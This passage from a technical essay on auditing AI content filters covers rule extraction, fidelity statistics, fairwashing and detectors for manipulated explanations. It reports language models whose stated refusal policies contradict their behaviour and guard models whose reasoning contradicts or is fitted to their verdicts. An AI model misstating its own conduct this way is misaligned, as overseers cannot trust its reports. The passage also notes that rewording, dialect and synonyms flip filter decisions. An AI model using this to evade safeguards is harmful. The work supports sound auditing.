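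A paraphrase in the same language can change a filter's decision. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model reword answers and ran six guard models on every version. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

At least one paraphrase reversed the guard model's decision in fewer than 1% of cases when the model had rated the original answer as clearly safe, but in between 36% and 75% of cases when it had rated the original as clearly unsafe. The round percentages in the unsafe group (50%, 60% and 75%) suggest that it contained few answers. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, because the model that wrote them also judged whether they were equivalent. Still, the result suggests that decisions to block may be much less stable than decisions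 to allow.

Such reversals limit the fidelity of rules made only of concepts. Two paraphrases have the same concepts, so the rules give them the same decision. If the filter gives them opposite decisions, the rules must fail to match the filter on one of them. If a filter reverses its decision on 10% of paraphrase pairs, the fidelity of such rules across all the paired prompts can be at most 95%.

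### When the filter blocks 200 prompts in 10,000

Suppose the final test set contains 10,000 prompts and the filter blocks 200 of them. The rule set correctly predicts 120 of these blocks and predicts another 60 for prompts the filter allowed.

| | Filter blocks | Filter allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules block | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Rules allow | 80 | 9,740 | 9,820 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

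The rule set's fidelity is (120 + 9,740) / 10,000, or 98.6%. The rule "allow everything" agrees with the filter on 9,800 prompts, so its fidelity is 98%, only 0.6 percentage points lower.

Recall is the share of the filter's blocks that the rules also block. Here it is 120 / 200, or 60%, compared with 0% for "allow everything". Precision is the share of the rules' blocks that the filter also blocks, here 120 / 180, or 67%. Neither measure includes the 9,740 prompts that both allow, so a large number of ordinary prompts can't make rules that describe the blocks poorly look accurate.

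Cohen's kappa combines everything in the table into one number by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement pₒ is the fidelity, 0.986. The expected agreement pₑ is the agreement between two unrelated sets of decisions, one blocking 2% of prompts and the other 1.8%. They would agree on blocking 0.02 × 0.018 of the prompts and on allowing 0.98 × 0.982, for a total of 0.9627. Kappa is therefore 0.0233 / 0.0373, or 0.62. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, and "allow everything" gives 0.

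Rare blocks also make "allow" rules look better than they are. If the filter allows 98% of all prompts, the rule "if the prompt mentions cleaning products, allow" might have 95% precision. But the filter then blocks 5% of prompts that mention cleaning products, two and a half times its usual 2%, so mentioning them makes a block more likely. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) describes a data set in which a standard search for common, precise rules had this problem. In each of the top 197,183,686 rules, the conditions made the conclusion less likely. Auditors should therefore compare the precision of an "allow" rule with the share of all prompts that the filter allows.

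### What a clean record proves

A rule may agree with the filter on every held-out prompt it covers and still have exceptions. If the true exception rate is e, the chance of seeing n matches and no exceptions is (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 40 matches, e is 7.2%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the filter departs from the rule on no more than 7.2% of the prompts the rule covers. One exception among the 40 would raise the limit to 11.3%. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor needs 299 matches without an exception.

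The limit applies to one rule chosen in advance. If an auditor tests 20 rules and wants 95% confidence in all 20 limits together, they can replace 0.05 with 0.05 / 20. Forty matches without an exception then give an upper limit of 13.9% on each rule's exception rate.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are unrelated. When they come in groups of m, such as m prompts per template, n prompts carry roughly as much information as this many unrelated ones:

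n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The correlation ρ is 0 if results within a group of prompts are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if all prompts in a group always give the same result. With four templates, ten prompts from each and a correlation of 0.5, the 40 matches count as about seven independent matches, so the limit on the exception rate is about 35%.

A random sample of 8,000 prompts would include only about 40 that test a rule covering 0.5% of traffic. An auditor can check whether a prompt meets a rule's conditions without running the filter, so they can search a large collection for matching prompts, draw some at random and send just those to the filter.

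Estimating recall precisely takes many blocked prompts. In the example with 10,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for fidelity is narrow (98.4% to 98.8%), but the interval for recall runs from 53% to 67% because only 200 of the prompts were blocked. Estimating recall to within 5 percentage points would take about 370 blocked prompts, or 18,500 prompts in total at this block rate. An operator can get the blocked prompts more easily by drawing a random sample from the log of blocked prompts.

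### Extracting the rules again

High fidelity doesn't guarantee that a second extraction would give similar rules. Suppose two rule sets, extracted from different samples of prompts, both have exactly the results in the table above. They must agree on at least 97.2% of prompts, but of the 180 prompts each set blocks, as few as 40 may be the same. In that case, readers would get a rather different account of what the filter blocks depending on which set an auditor published.

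The auditor therefore gets a better measure of consistency from the prompts that at least one rule set blocks. In the worst case here, the two sets together block 320 different prompts, and both block 12.5% of those. The auditor can also count how often each rule reappears across ten or twenty extractions on fresh samples. Two rules that cover nearly the same prompts should count as the same rule, even if their wording differs.

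Leaving out one source of prompts at a time is a harder test. Fomin did this for the features of a linear probe. If feature j has weight wⱼ in the full probe and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ when data set i is missing, its retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever data set is missing. A low or negative retention means its weight depends on one data set. For one model, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights had a retention below 0.5, the cut-off Fomin chose. With other cut-offs, the number ranged from 7 to 28. The equivalent test for extracted rules is to repeat the extraction, leaving out one source at a time, and drop or flag any rule that disappears.

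### Four requirements for a surrogate

A surrogate is a simple procedure that stands in for a complicated model, as an extracted rule set stands in for a filter. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, required more of a surrogate than agreement. They studied three networks that read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. They called a surrogate faithful if it met four conditions:

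1. Its predicted probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
2. Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's.
3. Kappa between its decisions and the model's is at least 0.8 on held-out data.
4. It still matches the model after an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network that the rule mentions.

The rules in this study are short procedures rather than if-then statements. For the models TabPFNv2 and Mitra, the rule is a vote among the labelled examples, weighted by the network's attention to each one at its ninth layer. For TabICLv2, the rule averages the network's representations of the examples in each class and picks the class with the nearest average.

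| Model and task | Rule | Correlation | Accuracy | Kappa | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, few classes | Weighted vote | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| TabPFNv2, ten classes | Weighted vote | fail | borderline | borderline | pass |
| TabPFNv2, predicting numbers | Weighted vote | pass | pass | – | pass |
| TabICLv2, classes | Nearest average | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| TabICLv2, predicting numbers | Linear version of nearest average | fail | fail | – | pass |
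| Mitra, classes | Weighted vote | pass | borderline (4.5 points) | pass | pass |

The verdict on TabPFNv2 is lenient. Biloš and colleagues apply the accuracy condition to the average over all 49 classification data sets, where the vote is 5.0 points less accurate than the model. That gap exceeds the limit, and TabPFNv2 passes only on the data sets with fewer classes. Mitra's gap of 4.5 points also exceeds the limit, although its published verdict is "borderline".

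The interventions also show less than the fourth condition requires. For TabPFNv2, Biloš and colleagues made the attention at the ninth layer uniform, and accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about what always giving the same answer would achieve. This is good evidence that the model depends on that attention, but it doesn't show that the model uses the attention only for the vote. Biloš and colleagues say later layers may contribute when there are many classes.

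The study also suggests that agreement alone is weak evidence that a rule describes a particular model. On average, the weighted vote gave the same answer as TabPFNv2, the model it describes, on 87.4% of cases, and the same answer as TabICLv2, which works differently, on 86.2%. Two good models agree on most cases because both are usually right, so a rule that matches one will tend to match the other.

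An auditor can check whether the extracted rules describe a particular filter by also measuring their fidelity to a second filter. If the rules match both filters about equally well, they mostly describe what the filters have in common, such as blocking requests for bombs. The cases where the filters disagree then provide a better test.

Of the four conditions, similar accuracy adds the least for a filter, because a fidelity of 97% already guarantees it. Auditors need scores to test correlation and access to the network to carry out the intervention, though without that access they can still change the prompts. Bonasera and Carrizosa describe a weaker check on how a model reaches its decisions, which compares how the features rank by importance in the model and in the rules.

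### Proving something about a whole region

All these tests use a finite number of prompts. In May 2026, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, published a way to check a guard classifier on infinitely many inputs at once. It applies to the last step of the classifier, after a language model has turned the text into a list of numbers x. That step computes

f(x) = σ(w·x + b)

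The function σ turns any number into a probability and always rises with its input. The classifier blocks the text if f(x) is above a threshold τ.

Take a box in which each number xᵢ lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. The lowest value of w·x + b in the box is

z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, the classifier blocks every point in the box. Some methods use the same property of linear scores to extract boxes from a linear SVM without mistakes. Suppose w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and the threshold is 0.5, with x₁ between 0.6 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.3. Then z_min = 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4 and σ(0.4) ≈ 0.60, so the classifier blocks the whole box. If x₂ can go up to 0.8, z_min falls to −0.1 and σ(−0.1) ≈ 0.48, so the classifier doesn't block every point.

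Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and ran 10,000 exchanges labelled as toxic through each. They rotated the axes so that a box would fit the resulting points tightly, then drew either one box around all of them or several boxes around clusters. Every configuration failed for all three classifiers, at both thresholds they tried.

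The single boxes were bound to fail because some of the exchanges used to build them already scored below the threshold. The lowest scores were 0.070, 0.002 and 0.003, against thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. Running the classifier on the 10,000 exchanges was enough to find these misses, and the proof added little. It would have added more if Kezins and colleagues had first removed the misses and then checked whether the remaining boxes passed.

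They also tried a less strict version, in which they fitted one or more bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the points and calculated what share of the fitted distribution lies above the threshold.

| Classifier | Toxic test exchanges caught | Share of the distribution above the threshold | Share with the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% |
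| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% (same threshold) |

The first column comes from 100 toxic exchanges that also helped to set the thresholds, so it may be too favourable. Even so, the figures show that the calculated and measured shares can be far apart. For BERT, the calculated share at the lower threshold of 0.13 rounds to 100%, yet at least one of the real exchanges scored 0.070. The calculation is exact for the fitted distribution, but that distribution only approximates where toxic texts lie.

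If a box passes, no text that lands inside it is an exception, however unusual the text is or however hard an attacker searches. No sample can establish this. Forty matches still allow for an exception rate of 7.2%, and a million matches still allow for a few exceptions per million.

The proof's main gap is that it doesn't show whether a text lands in the box. For Llama-3.1-8B, the single box contained only 23% of new toxic exchanges. The method applies only to the last step of the classifier, so it can't show that an attacker's rewording would stay in the box. It also doesn't cover kinds of harm missing from the 10,000 exchanges. A failed box is just as hard to interpret, because Kezins and colleagues can't turn the failing point back into text, and there may be no text that produces it.

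A box that passes verification would amount to a rule with a precision of exactly 100%, but its conditions would be ranges of unlabelled numbers. To connect it to a rule in words, such as "if the text insults an ethnic group, block", an auditor would have to collect texts that meet the rule's condition and count how many fall inside the box. If 40 out of 40 do, up to 7.2% of such texts could still fall outside it, where the proof doesn't apply.

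## How extracted rules mislead, and how to find out

Rules can match a filter's decisions on nearly every held-out prompt and still mislead readers about what the filter reacts to. Held-out prompts usually come from the same source as the prompts used to extract the rules, so a coincidental pattern in one set tends to appear in the other.

### A word that accompanies blocks

Suppose an auditor collects 100 prompts about weapons and 100 on other topics, and the filter blocks every weapons prompt and allows the rest. Most of the people who wrote the weapons prompts want to make a weapon.

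| | Contains "make" | Does not contain "make" |
|---|---|---|
| About weapons (blocked) | 95 | 5 |
| Other topics (allowed) | 5 | 95 |

The rule "if the prompt contains 'make', block" agrees with the filter on 190 of the 200 prompts, so its fidelity is 95%, even if the filter ignores the word completely. A fresh sample from the same source would give about the same figure. The only evidence against the rule is the ten prompts that contain the word without the topic or the topic without the word, and an auditor could easily dismiss them as noise.

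Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that even without noise, an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still use the wrong feature. In their proof, two features always have the same value. The classifier uses only one and the explanation uses only the other, so their outputs match on every input.

Diederich's rules for an emotion classifier looked odd because none of them named an emotion. But a reader has little reason to question "make" in a rule for a weapons filter, because it seems sensible for the filter to react to that word.

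Paired prompts can show whether the filter responds to the word or the topic. The auditor writes two versions of a prompt that differ only in the property named in the rule, and sends both to the filter.

| With "make" | Without "make" |
|---|---|
| How do I make a crossbow? | How do I build a crossbow? |
| How do I make a bookshelf? | How do I build a bookshelf? |

If the rule is right, the filter blocks both prompts on the left and allows both on the right. If the filter reacts to weapons, it blocks the top row and allows the bottom one.

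With n pairs, let b be the number in which the filter blocks only the version with the property, and c the number in which it blocks only the version without it. The property's estimated effect on the block rate is

(b − c) / n

Suppose b is 4 and c is 3 in 100 pairs. The estimated effect is 1 percentage point, whereas the rule predicts 100. If the property had no effect, each pair with different decisions would be equally likely to go either way, so a split of 4 to 3 is no evidence of an effect. A split of 12 to 0 would occur by chance about once in 4,000 tries. It would show that "make" changes some borderline decisions, but the estimated effect would still be only 12 points.

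The pairs need to cover both weapons and harmless topics, because an auditor who tested only one kind could miss a real effect. If a filter blocks any prompt that mentions a weapon or contains "make", replacing the word in the crossbow prompt changes nothing, because the topic alone triggers the block. If the filter requires both the topic and the word, replacing the word in the bookshelf prompt changes nothing, because the filter allows both versions. It is best to report the results for the two kinds of topic separately.

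### What can go wrong with a pair

Deleting the word is the easiest way to make a pair but usually the worst, because the filter may react to the broken English ("How do I a crossbow?"). Replacing the word is better, but the replacement can change the request ("How do I buy a crossbow?") or affect the filter itself. Using several replacements, such as "build", "construct" and "put together", makes it less likely that any one of them determines the result.

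Broader properties are harder to isolate. A fictional setting might add twenty words to a prompt, and the filter could be reacting to the length. A third version, with twenty added words about the weather, would help separate the two effects.

Pinneri and Louizos found that harmless rewording also changes some of filters' decisions, so the auditor needs control pairs that differ in something no rule mentions. If the filter changes its decision in 5% of the control pairs, a change in 5% of the test pairs is no evidence for the rule. Someone who hasn't seen the filter's decisions should check that the two versions of each prompt ask for the same thing, because an auditor who has seen them may be tempted to discard only the pairs with inconvenient results.

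The test prompts should also look like real ones. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Slack and colleagues with models that were biased on real data but looked unbiased when LIME or SHAP explained them. Both methods rely on altered inputs that often look unlike real data, and the models behaved differently on those inputs. An operator could likewise make a classifier behave differently on prompts that are obviously tests. It is therefore safer to start from prompts that people really sent and change one thing in each.

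### Several rule sets that fit equally well

Properties of prompts tend to occur together, so many different rule sets can describe the same decisions about equally well. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, define it as every model f of a given type for which

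L(f) ≤ (1 + τ) L(f*)

Here L is a measure of error, f* is a reference model such as the best explanation found, and τ sets how much worse than f* the other models may be. If the best rule set disagrees with the filter on 5% of prompts and τ is 0.2, the Rashomon set contains every rule set that disagrees on at most 6%.

These rule sets can lead readers to opposite conclusions. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a classifier that used race and gender to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. An explanation that could use those two features had a fidelity of 98.9%, and one that could not had 98.2%, so leaving them out lowered fidelity by less than one percentage point.

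They also derive a limit on how much fidelity such an omission can cost. Let E be the best explanation of a classifier B, and let E₊ be the best one without the forbidden features. Writing L for the share of inputs on which two models disagree,

L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A

ε_R is how often B disagrees with the closest classifier, simple or complex, that doesn't use the forbidden features. It is small when the other features contain nearly the same information. ε_A is the fidelity lost when an explanation of that closest classifier must avoid the forbidden features. Suppose the best rules disagree with a filter on 3% of prompts, and ε_R and ε_A are each 1%. Rules that hide the forbidden features then disagree with the filter on at most 3 + 2 + 1 = 6% of prompts.

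For text, ε_R will often be small. Dialect shows in spelling, grammar and word choice, so even if the rules are not allowed to mention dialect, a few spellings can serve as a proxy for it.

An auditor can look for the alternatives by extracting many rule sets and counting how often each property appears in those whose fidelity is within a percentage point of the best. The auditor can then ban a property from the vocabulary and extract the rules again. If fidelity falls from 95% to 94.5%, the auditor can't tell from the recorded decisions whether the filter uses that property, and needs paired prompts to find out. A fall to 80% is stronger evidence that the filter uses it, although the property may still stand for something the vocabulary can't express.

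### Failures that the average hides

Suppose the extracted rules match the classifier's output on 97% of 9,500 prompts in standard English and 70% of 500 prompts in a dialect. Overall fidelity is 95.7%, and few readers would guess from that figure that the rules fail to match the classifier on 30% of the dialect prompts.

Language models, at least, respond very differently to unusual wording. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) sent four models 450 harmful prompts and 9,000 altered versions, including some in dialect, with misspellings or in other languages. The refusal rate was 19 to 52 percentage points lower on the altered versions. The method of counting refusals may explain some of the drop, because the first check looks for phrases such as "I cannot" and could miss a refusal in Chinese. If a filter's decisions also changed with the wording, rules about topics couldn't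 capture those changes.

Measuring fidelity separately for each group would reveal the 70%, but it isn't always enough. In the following example, the rules have the same fidelity for both groups.

| | Standard English | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Filter blocks | 100 | 200 |
| Rules block | 150 | 150 |
| Both block | 98 | 148 |
| Fidelity | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Share of the filter's blocks that the rules find | 98% | 74% |
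| Share of the filter's allowed prompts that the rules block | 5.8% | 0.25% |

The filter blocks dialect prompts twice as often as standard English prompts, but the extracted rules predict blocks equally often for both groups. The rules predict blocks that the filter doesn't make in standard English, and miss blocks that it does make in dialect. Because the number of errors is the same in each group, only the last two rows of the table show the problem.

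An auditor who can query the filter should measure the difference in block rates directly from the filter's decisions. The last two rows then show whether the rules reproduce that difference. Each group needs enough blocked prompts for this comparison.

The auditor also has to think of the right groups to test. A small decision tree fitted to predict where the rules and the filter disagree can suggest groups the auditor missed. A branch such as "asks about medication and is written in Spanish" describes a group to test on new prompts.

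### Choosing the flattering rule set

Nobody in the examples so far was trying to deceive anyone, but an operator who supplies the rules has a reason to pick the most flattering set that fits. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines the term as creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values.

They imagined a company whose customers demand an explanation of its decisions. The company has an unfair model, and wants a rule list that agrees with the model but looks fairer. Unfairness here is the difference between two groups in how often they get the favourable decision. Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists with a low value of

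(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λK

K is the number of rules and λ is the penalty per rule. With β at 0, this is ordinary rule extraction with a preference for short lists. Raising β makes the list look fairer but somewhat reduces its fidelity.

They trained random forests on two data sets and ran LaundryML with 12 combinations of β and λ on each, collecting 50 rule lists per run. They then picked the rule list with the highest fidelity among those with less than half the forest's unfairness.

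| Data | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (women and men) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending within two years (by race) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An auditor might well reject the second rule list for its low fidelity, but could accept a list with 90.8% fidelity. A separate tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the income model but the least important in the rule list.

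Explanations of single decisions were even easier to manipulate. LaundryML took each rejected woman whose nearest neighbours in the income data showed unequal treatment of women and men. It then searched for a rule list that also rejected her but treated the women and men among those neighbours equally. With β at 0.9, it found one for every such woman. An explanation of one decision has to match the model only on that decision, so many different rule lists can qualify.

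The 2019 rule lists had slightly lower fidelity on new people than on the group they were made for, which suggested that held-out tests might expose them. The 2021 study tested this with four data sets, four kinds of model and four measures of unfairness. Logistic regression explanations kept fidelity above 92% on the income data and above 81% on the reoffending data, with less than half the model's unfairness. Results on a separate test set were similar, so a held-out test would miss most of the manipulated explanations. Fidelity was above 90% on a third data set, about credit card defaults, but there was little unfairness to hide there, at most 0.04 for any model.

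The manipulated explanations also worked for models they weren't made for. One had 95% fidelity to the neural network it was designed to explain, and between 93% and 95% fidelity to three other kinds of model. An operator who updates a filter might therefore be able to keep using the same misleading rules.

### Whether readers notice

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how such explanations affect people who know something about the subject. They first asked 47 law students which features a bail classifier should and shouldn't use. The students were clearest that it shouldn't use race and gender, and they most wanted it to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender but neither of the two features the students most wanted.

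In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier's real rules or one of three explanations, and decided whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's real rules | 100% | 9% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
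| Explanation with the wanted features only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are too large for chance to explain easily. The researchers had told the students that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but the students were evidently misled anyway. Approval is a poor sign of understanding. In the user study of GloVE, people found its rules more useful than the alternative but were no better at predicting the guard model's decisions.

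Readers of extracted rules should therefore never assume that the filter ignores a property because the rules omit it. One possible remedy is to let readers ask for other explanations. When six other students could request separate rules for each race or gender, only one trusted the classifier. An auditor can similarly extract separate rules for each dialect or language, which makes differences in treatment harder to miss.

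### Detecting a chosen explanation

Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, base a detector on the pattern in the dialect table. For each group, they calculate T, the share of the model's positive decisions that the explanation reproduces, and F, the share of its negative decisions that the explanation turns into positive ones. They then add up

p₀ × ln(p₀ / p₁)

over the four rates T, 1 − T, F and 1 − F, where p₀ is the rate in the first group and p₁ the rate in the second. The result is 0 if the explanation makes the same kinds of errors in both groups. For the dialect table it is 0.35.

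In the experiments, the measure rose as explanations hid more unfairness. On the reoffending data, halving the unfairness of decision trees that explained a random forest quadrupled the measure. However, the result of a check depends heavily on the alarm threshold. One model had an unfairness of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, a dishonest company that knew about the detector could still produce an explanation with no unfairness. With a threshold of 0.1, the lowest unfairness it could achieve was 0.107.

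The threshold can't be zero, because honest explanations have uneven errors too. Even with perfectly even errors, an honest explanation shows less unfairness than the model has:

unfairness of the explanation = unfairness of the model × (T − F)

If T is 95% and F is 2%, a difference of 10 percentage points in a filter's block rates becomes a difference of 9.3 points in the rules' block rates. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that only a fair model removes the problem entirely.

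An operator might also manipulate an audit before anyone extracts a rule, by giving the auditor different decisions from those that users get. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) looks for inconsistencies between two sources of data about the same system. On the income data, the test detected one kind of manipulation 80% of the time and another 37% of the time. For a filter, the second source could be decisions collected through ordinary user accounts.

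The operator might also choose the prompts. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) measures how far someone would have to shift an audit data set to make a model pass a common fairness check. On three of seven data sets, the shift needed rounded to 0.00 on the study's scale, so an auditor could hardly notice it. Auditors should draw their own prompts wherever they can. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), nobody yet knows how to design an audit that withstands advanced manipulation.

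Hinns and colleagues asked whether full disclosure would help with counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have to change for them to get a different decision. In one test, the provider claimed to pick the explanation that changes the fewest features, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the code, the model and the random seeds. The first ten explanations all fitted the stated criterion, but eight of the first 100 did not.

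A more basic limit of disclosure is that rerunning the code can't reveal runs the provider threw away. It shows only that the provider could have obtained the explanation in the stated way. Manipulated explanations also don't have to look worse. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the runs that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted runs. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the procedure, including the seeds, in advance. For rule extraction, the auditor or a common standard would have to set the vocabulary, learner and size limit before anyone sees a rule.

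### Asking a model for its policy

An apparent shortcut with a language model is to ask it what it refuses. Mittal tested how well such answers match the models' behaviour. The study covers general-purpose language models from 2024 and 2025, not filters. Mittal asked each model five questions about its policy in each of 45 categories of harm, such as when it refuses and whether fictional framing matters, and warned it in the prompt that a test would follow. A judge model then sorted the answers into absolute rules (always refuse), rules with exceptions, and answers too vague to test.

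The consistency score is the share of test prompts on which a model behaved as its stated rule predicts, averaged over the categories.

| Model | Absolute rules (of 45) | Consistency | Refusals, original prompts | Refusals, altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |

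DeepSeek-V3.1 stated that it always refuses requests for religious proselytizing, then complied with all ten original prompts in that category, including one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. The most consistent model, o4-mini, gave no testable policy for 13 of the 45 categories. Counting those as failures would lower its consistency score to 0.568, about the same as GPT-4.1's. All four models stated the same type of rule in only five categories.

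The low scores come largely from the altered prompts. Llama broke its stated rules 6,783 times, but there were only 450 original prompts. Every type of rule also predicted a refusal for the original harmful prompts, so the scores provide little evidence about whether the exceptions the models described are real. The judge was DeepSeek-V3.1, which the paper calls external although it is one of the four models under test. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with it on 87% of the classifications, so the overlap probably didn't distort the results much.

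An auditor can treat a guard model's description of its own policy as a set of candidate rules. For example, if the model writes "I block all requests for medical dosages", the auditor can measure that rule's coverage and precision, and test it with paired prompts. An untested description is evidence only of what the model writes when asked about its policy.

### Guard models that give reasons

Some guard models write out their reasoning before each verdict, but that reasoning doesn't always explain the verdict. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a guard model may describe a prompt as dangerous and then allow it, or find nothing wrong and then block it. The paper gives the frequency of these contradictions only in a chart.

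A language model scored, from 1 to 10, whether a guard model's reasoning applies the written policy correctly and whether its verdict follows from that reasoning. Guard models were then trained on high-scoring examples, and the activations involved in reasoning and in the verdict were adjusted to keep the two connected. For the seven-billion-parameter version, the combined score on prompts rose from 8.02 to 9.39, and average F1 at detecting harmful prompts rose from 70% to 82%. Without adjusting the activations, F1 was still 81%, so most of the improvement in detection came from the training examples. The untrained model scores 8.02 in one published table and 8.39 in another, so small differences in this score mean little.

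Consistent reasoning can still be a justification written to fit the verdict. Wang and colleagues' training examples encourage this, because the model that wrote the reasoning had already been given the correct verdict. A guard model trained on these examples learns to produce reasons that suit an answer, and we can't tell from the scores whether those reasons led to its answer.

Paired prompts can also test whether a guard model's stated reason determined its verdict. If the stated reason for a block is that the user wants to open someone else's lock, the auditor can change the prompt so that the lock belongs to the user. If the model still blocks the prompt but gives a new reason, the original reason probably didn't determine the verdict. With access to the model, an auditor can also replace the reasoning with its opposite and see whether the verdict changes to match.

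### Explaining a filter or using a readable one

Cynthia Rudin went further in her 2019 article *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, arguing that an explanation which matched the original model everywhere would make the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the people who rely on it can't tell where. Even where it agrees with the model, it may use different features. In one of her examples, journalists approximated the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, with a formula that included race. This doesn't prove that COMPAS uses race, because age and criminal record are correlated with race.

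Rudin also argued that readable models don't have to be less accurate. On tabular data with meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. If many different models are almost equally accurate, some of them are likely to be simple. She concluded that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when a readable one performs as well.

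The bail experiment supports her argument. The classifier was a set of readable rules, and 91% of the students who saw those rules rejected it. If readers see the model itself, nobody can fairwash it by choosing a flattering explanation.

The usual reply is that complex models are more accurate, which Lakkaraju and Bastani give as the reason for explaining them at all. This argument is much stronger for free text than for tables, because single words have no fixed meaning. In J-Miner's tests, 16 words from the text predicted a toxicity classifier's output barely better than a constant answer did. Those tests measured fidelity, not accuracy, and a larger word list would do better. But a filter made of word rules would also be easy to evade with a synonym, and publishing the rules would make evasion easier still.

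A second reply is that an imperfect rule can still be a true statement. "The filter blocked 96% of the tested prompts that mention a weapon and ask for instructions" is correct whatever happens inside the filter. It misleads only readers who think it describes why the filter blocked those prompts. Rudin would accept the statement, but she objects to calling such approximations explanations. Outside auditors can also reply that they have to examine the filter the operator uses, whether or not a better one could exist.

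A readable filter for free text would need conditions such as "asks for instructions", and the models that detect these concepts would be as opaque as a guard model. The filter would still be an improvement, because an auditor could trace a wrong block to a particular concept and test each detector separately. In a hybrid model, which sends an input to a black box only when no rule covers it, the rules would be the actual reason for every decision on the inputs they cover.

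Rudin also suggested requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable alternatives are. For a content filter, the organisation would have to build the concept-based version and publish its error rates next to the guard model's.

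## From rules to audit findings

A tested rule describes what a filter does. To turn the rule into an audit finding, the auditor also needs the operator's written policy to determine whether the filter should do it.

### Comparing a rule with the policy

Suppose a content filter's policy prohibits helping people get prescription drugs without a prescription and permits all other questions about these drugs. An auditor has extracted the rule "if the prompt names a prescription drug, block" from the filter, and the rule covers 100 held-out prompts. Two people who haven't seen the filter's decisions read the policy and label each prompt.

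| | Filter blocks | Filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| Policy prohibits | 10 | 4 |
| Policy permits | 80 | 6 |

The rule's precision is 90%, so it describes the filter well. But only 10 of the filter's 90 blocks enforce the policy. The other 80 block requests the policy permits, such as "Can I take ibuprofen with oxycodone?" The filter also misses four requests that the policy prohibits. The auditor would report the wrongful blocks and the misses as separate findings, because they harm different people and probably need different fixes.

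Most misses will be among allowed prompts that no "block" rule covers. To find them, the auditor has to label a random sample of allowed prompts, or test the filter with prompts that clearly violate the policy. If two labellers often disagree, the policy is unclear, which is also worth reporting.

The operator's policy may differ from the definitions used by a classifier it has bought. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* describes a service that scores text in 16 categories, including "Firearms & Weapons", which covers any content that mentions knives. A recipe that mentions a knife and scores high in that category is correctly classified under Google's definition. If a cooking site blocks the recipe because of that score, the fault lies in how the site uses the category, and retraining the classifier would be the wrong fix. The scores estimate how likely a text is to belong to a category, not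 how severe it is. In Google Cloud's example, "The robot punched me" may score higher than "The robot slashed me up".

### Filters that take the policy as input

An ordinary classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes its operator's policy as input and writes out its reasoning before its verdict. It can also name the policy rule it applied, according to the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* by OpenAI and ROOST, a developer of open-source safety tools.

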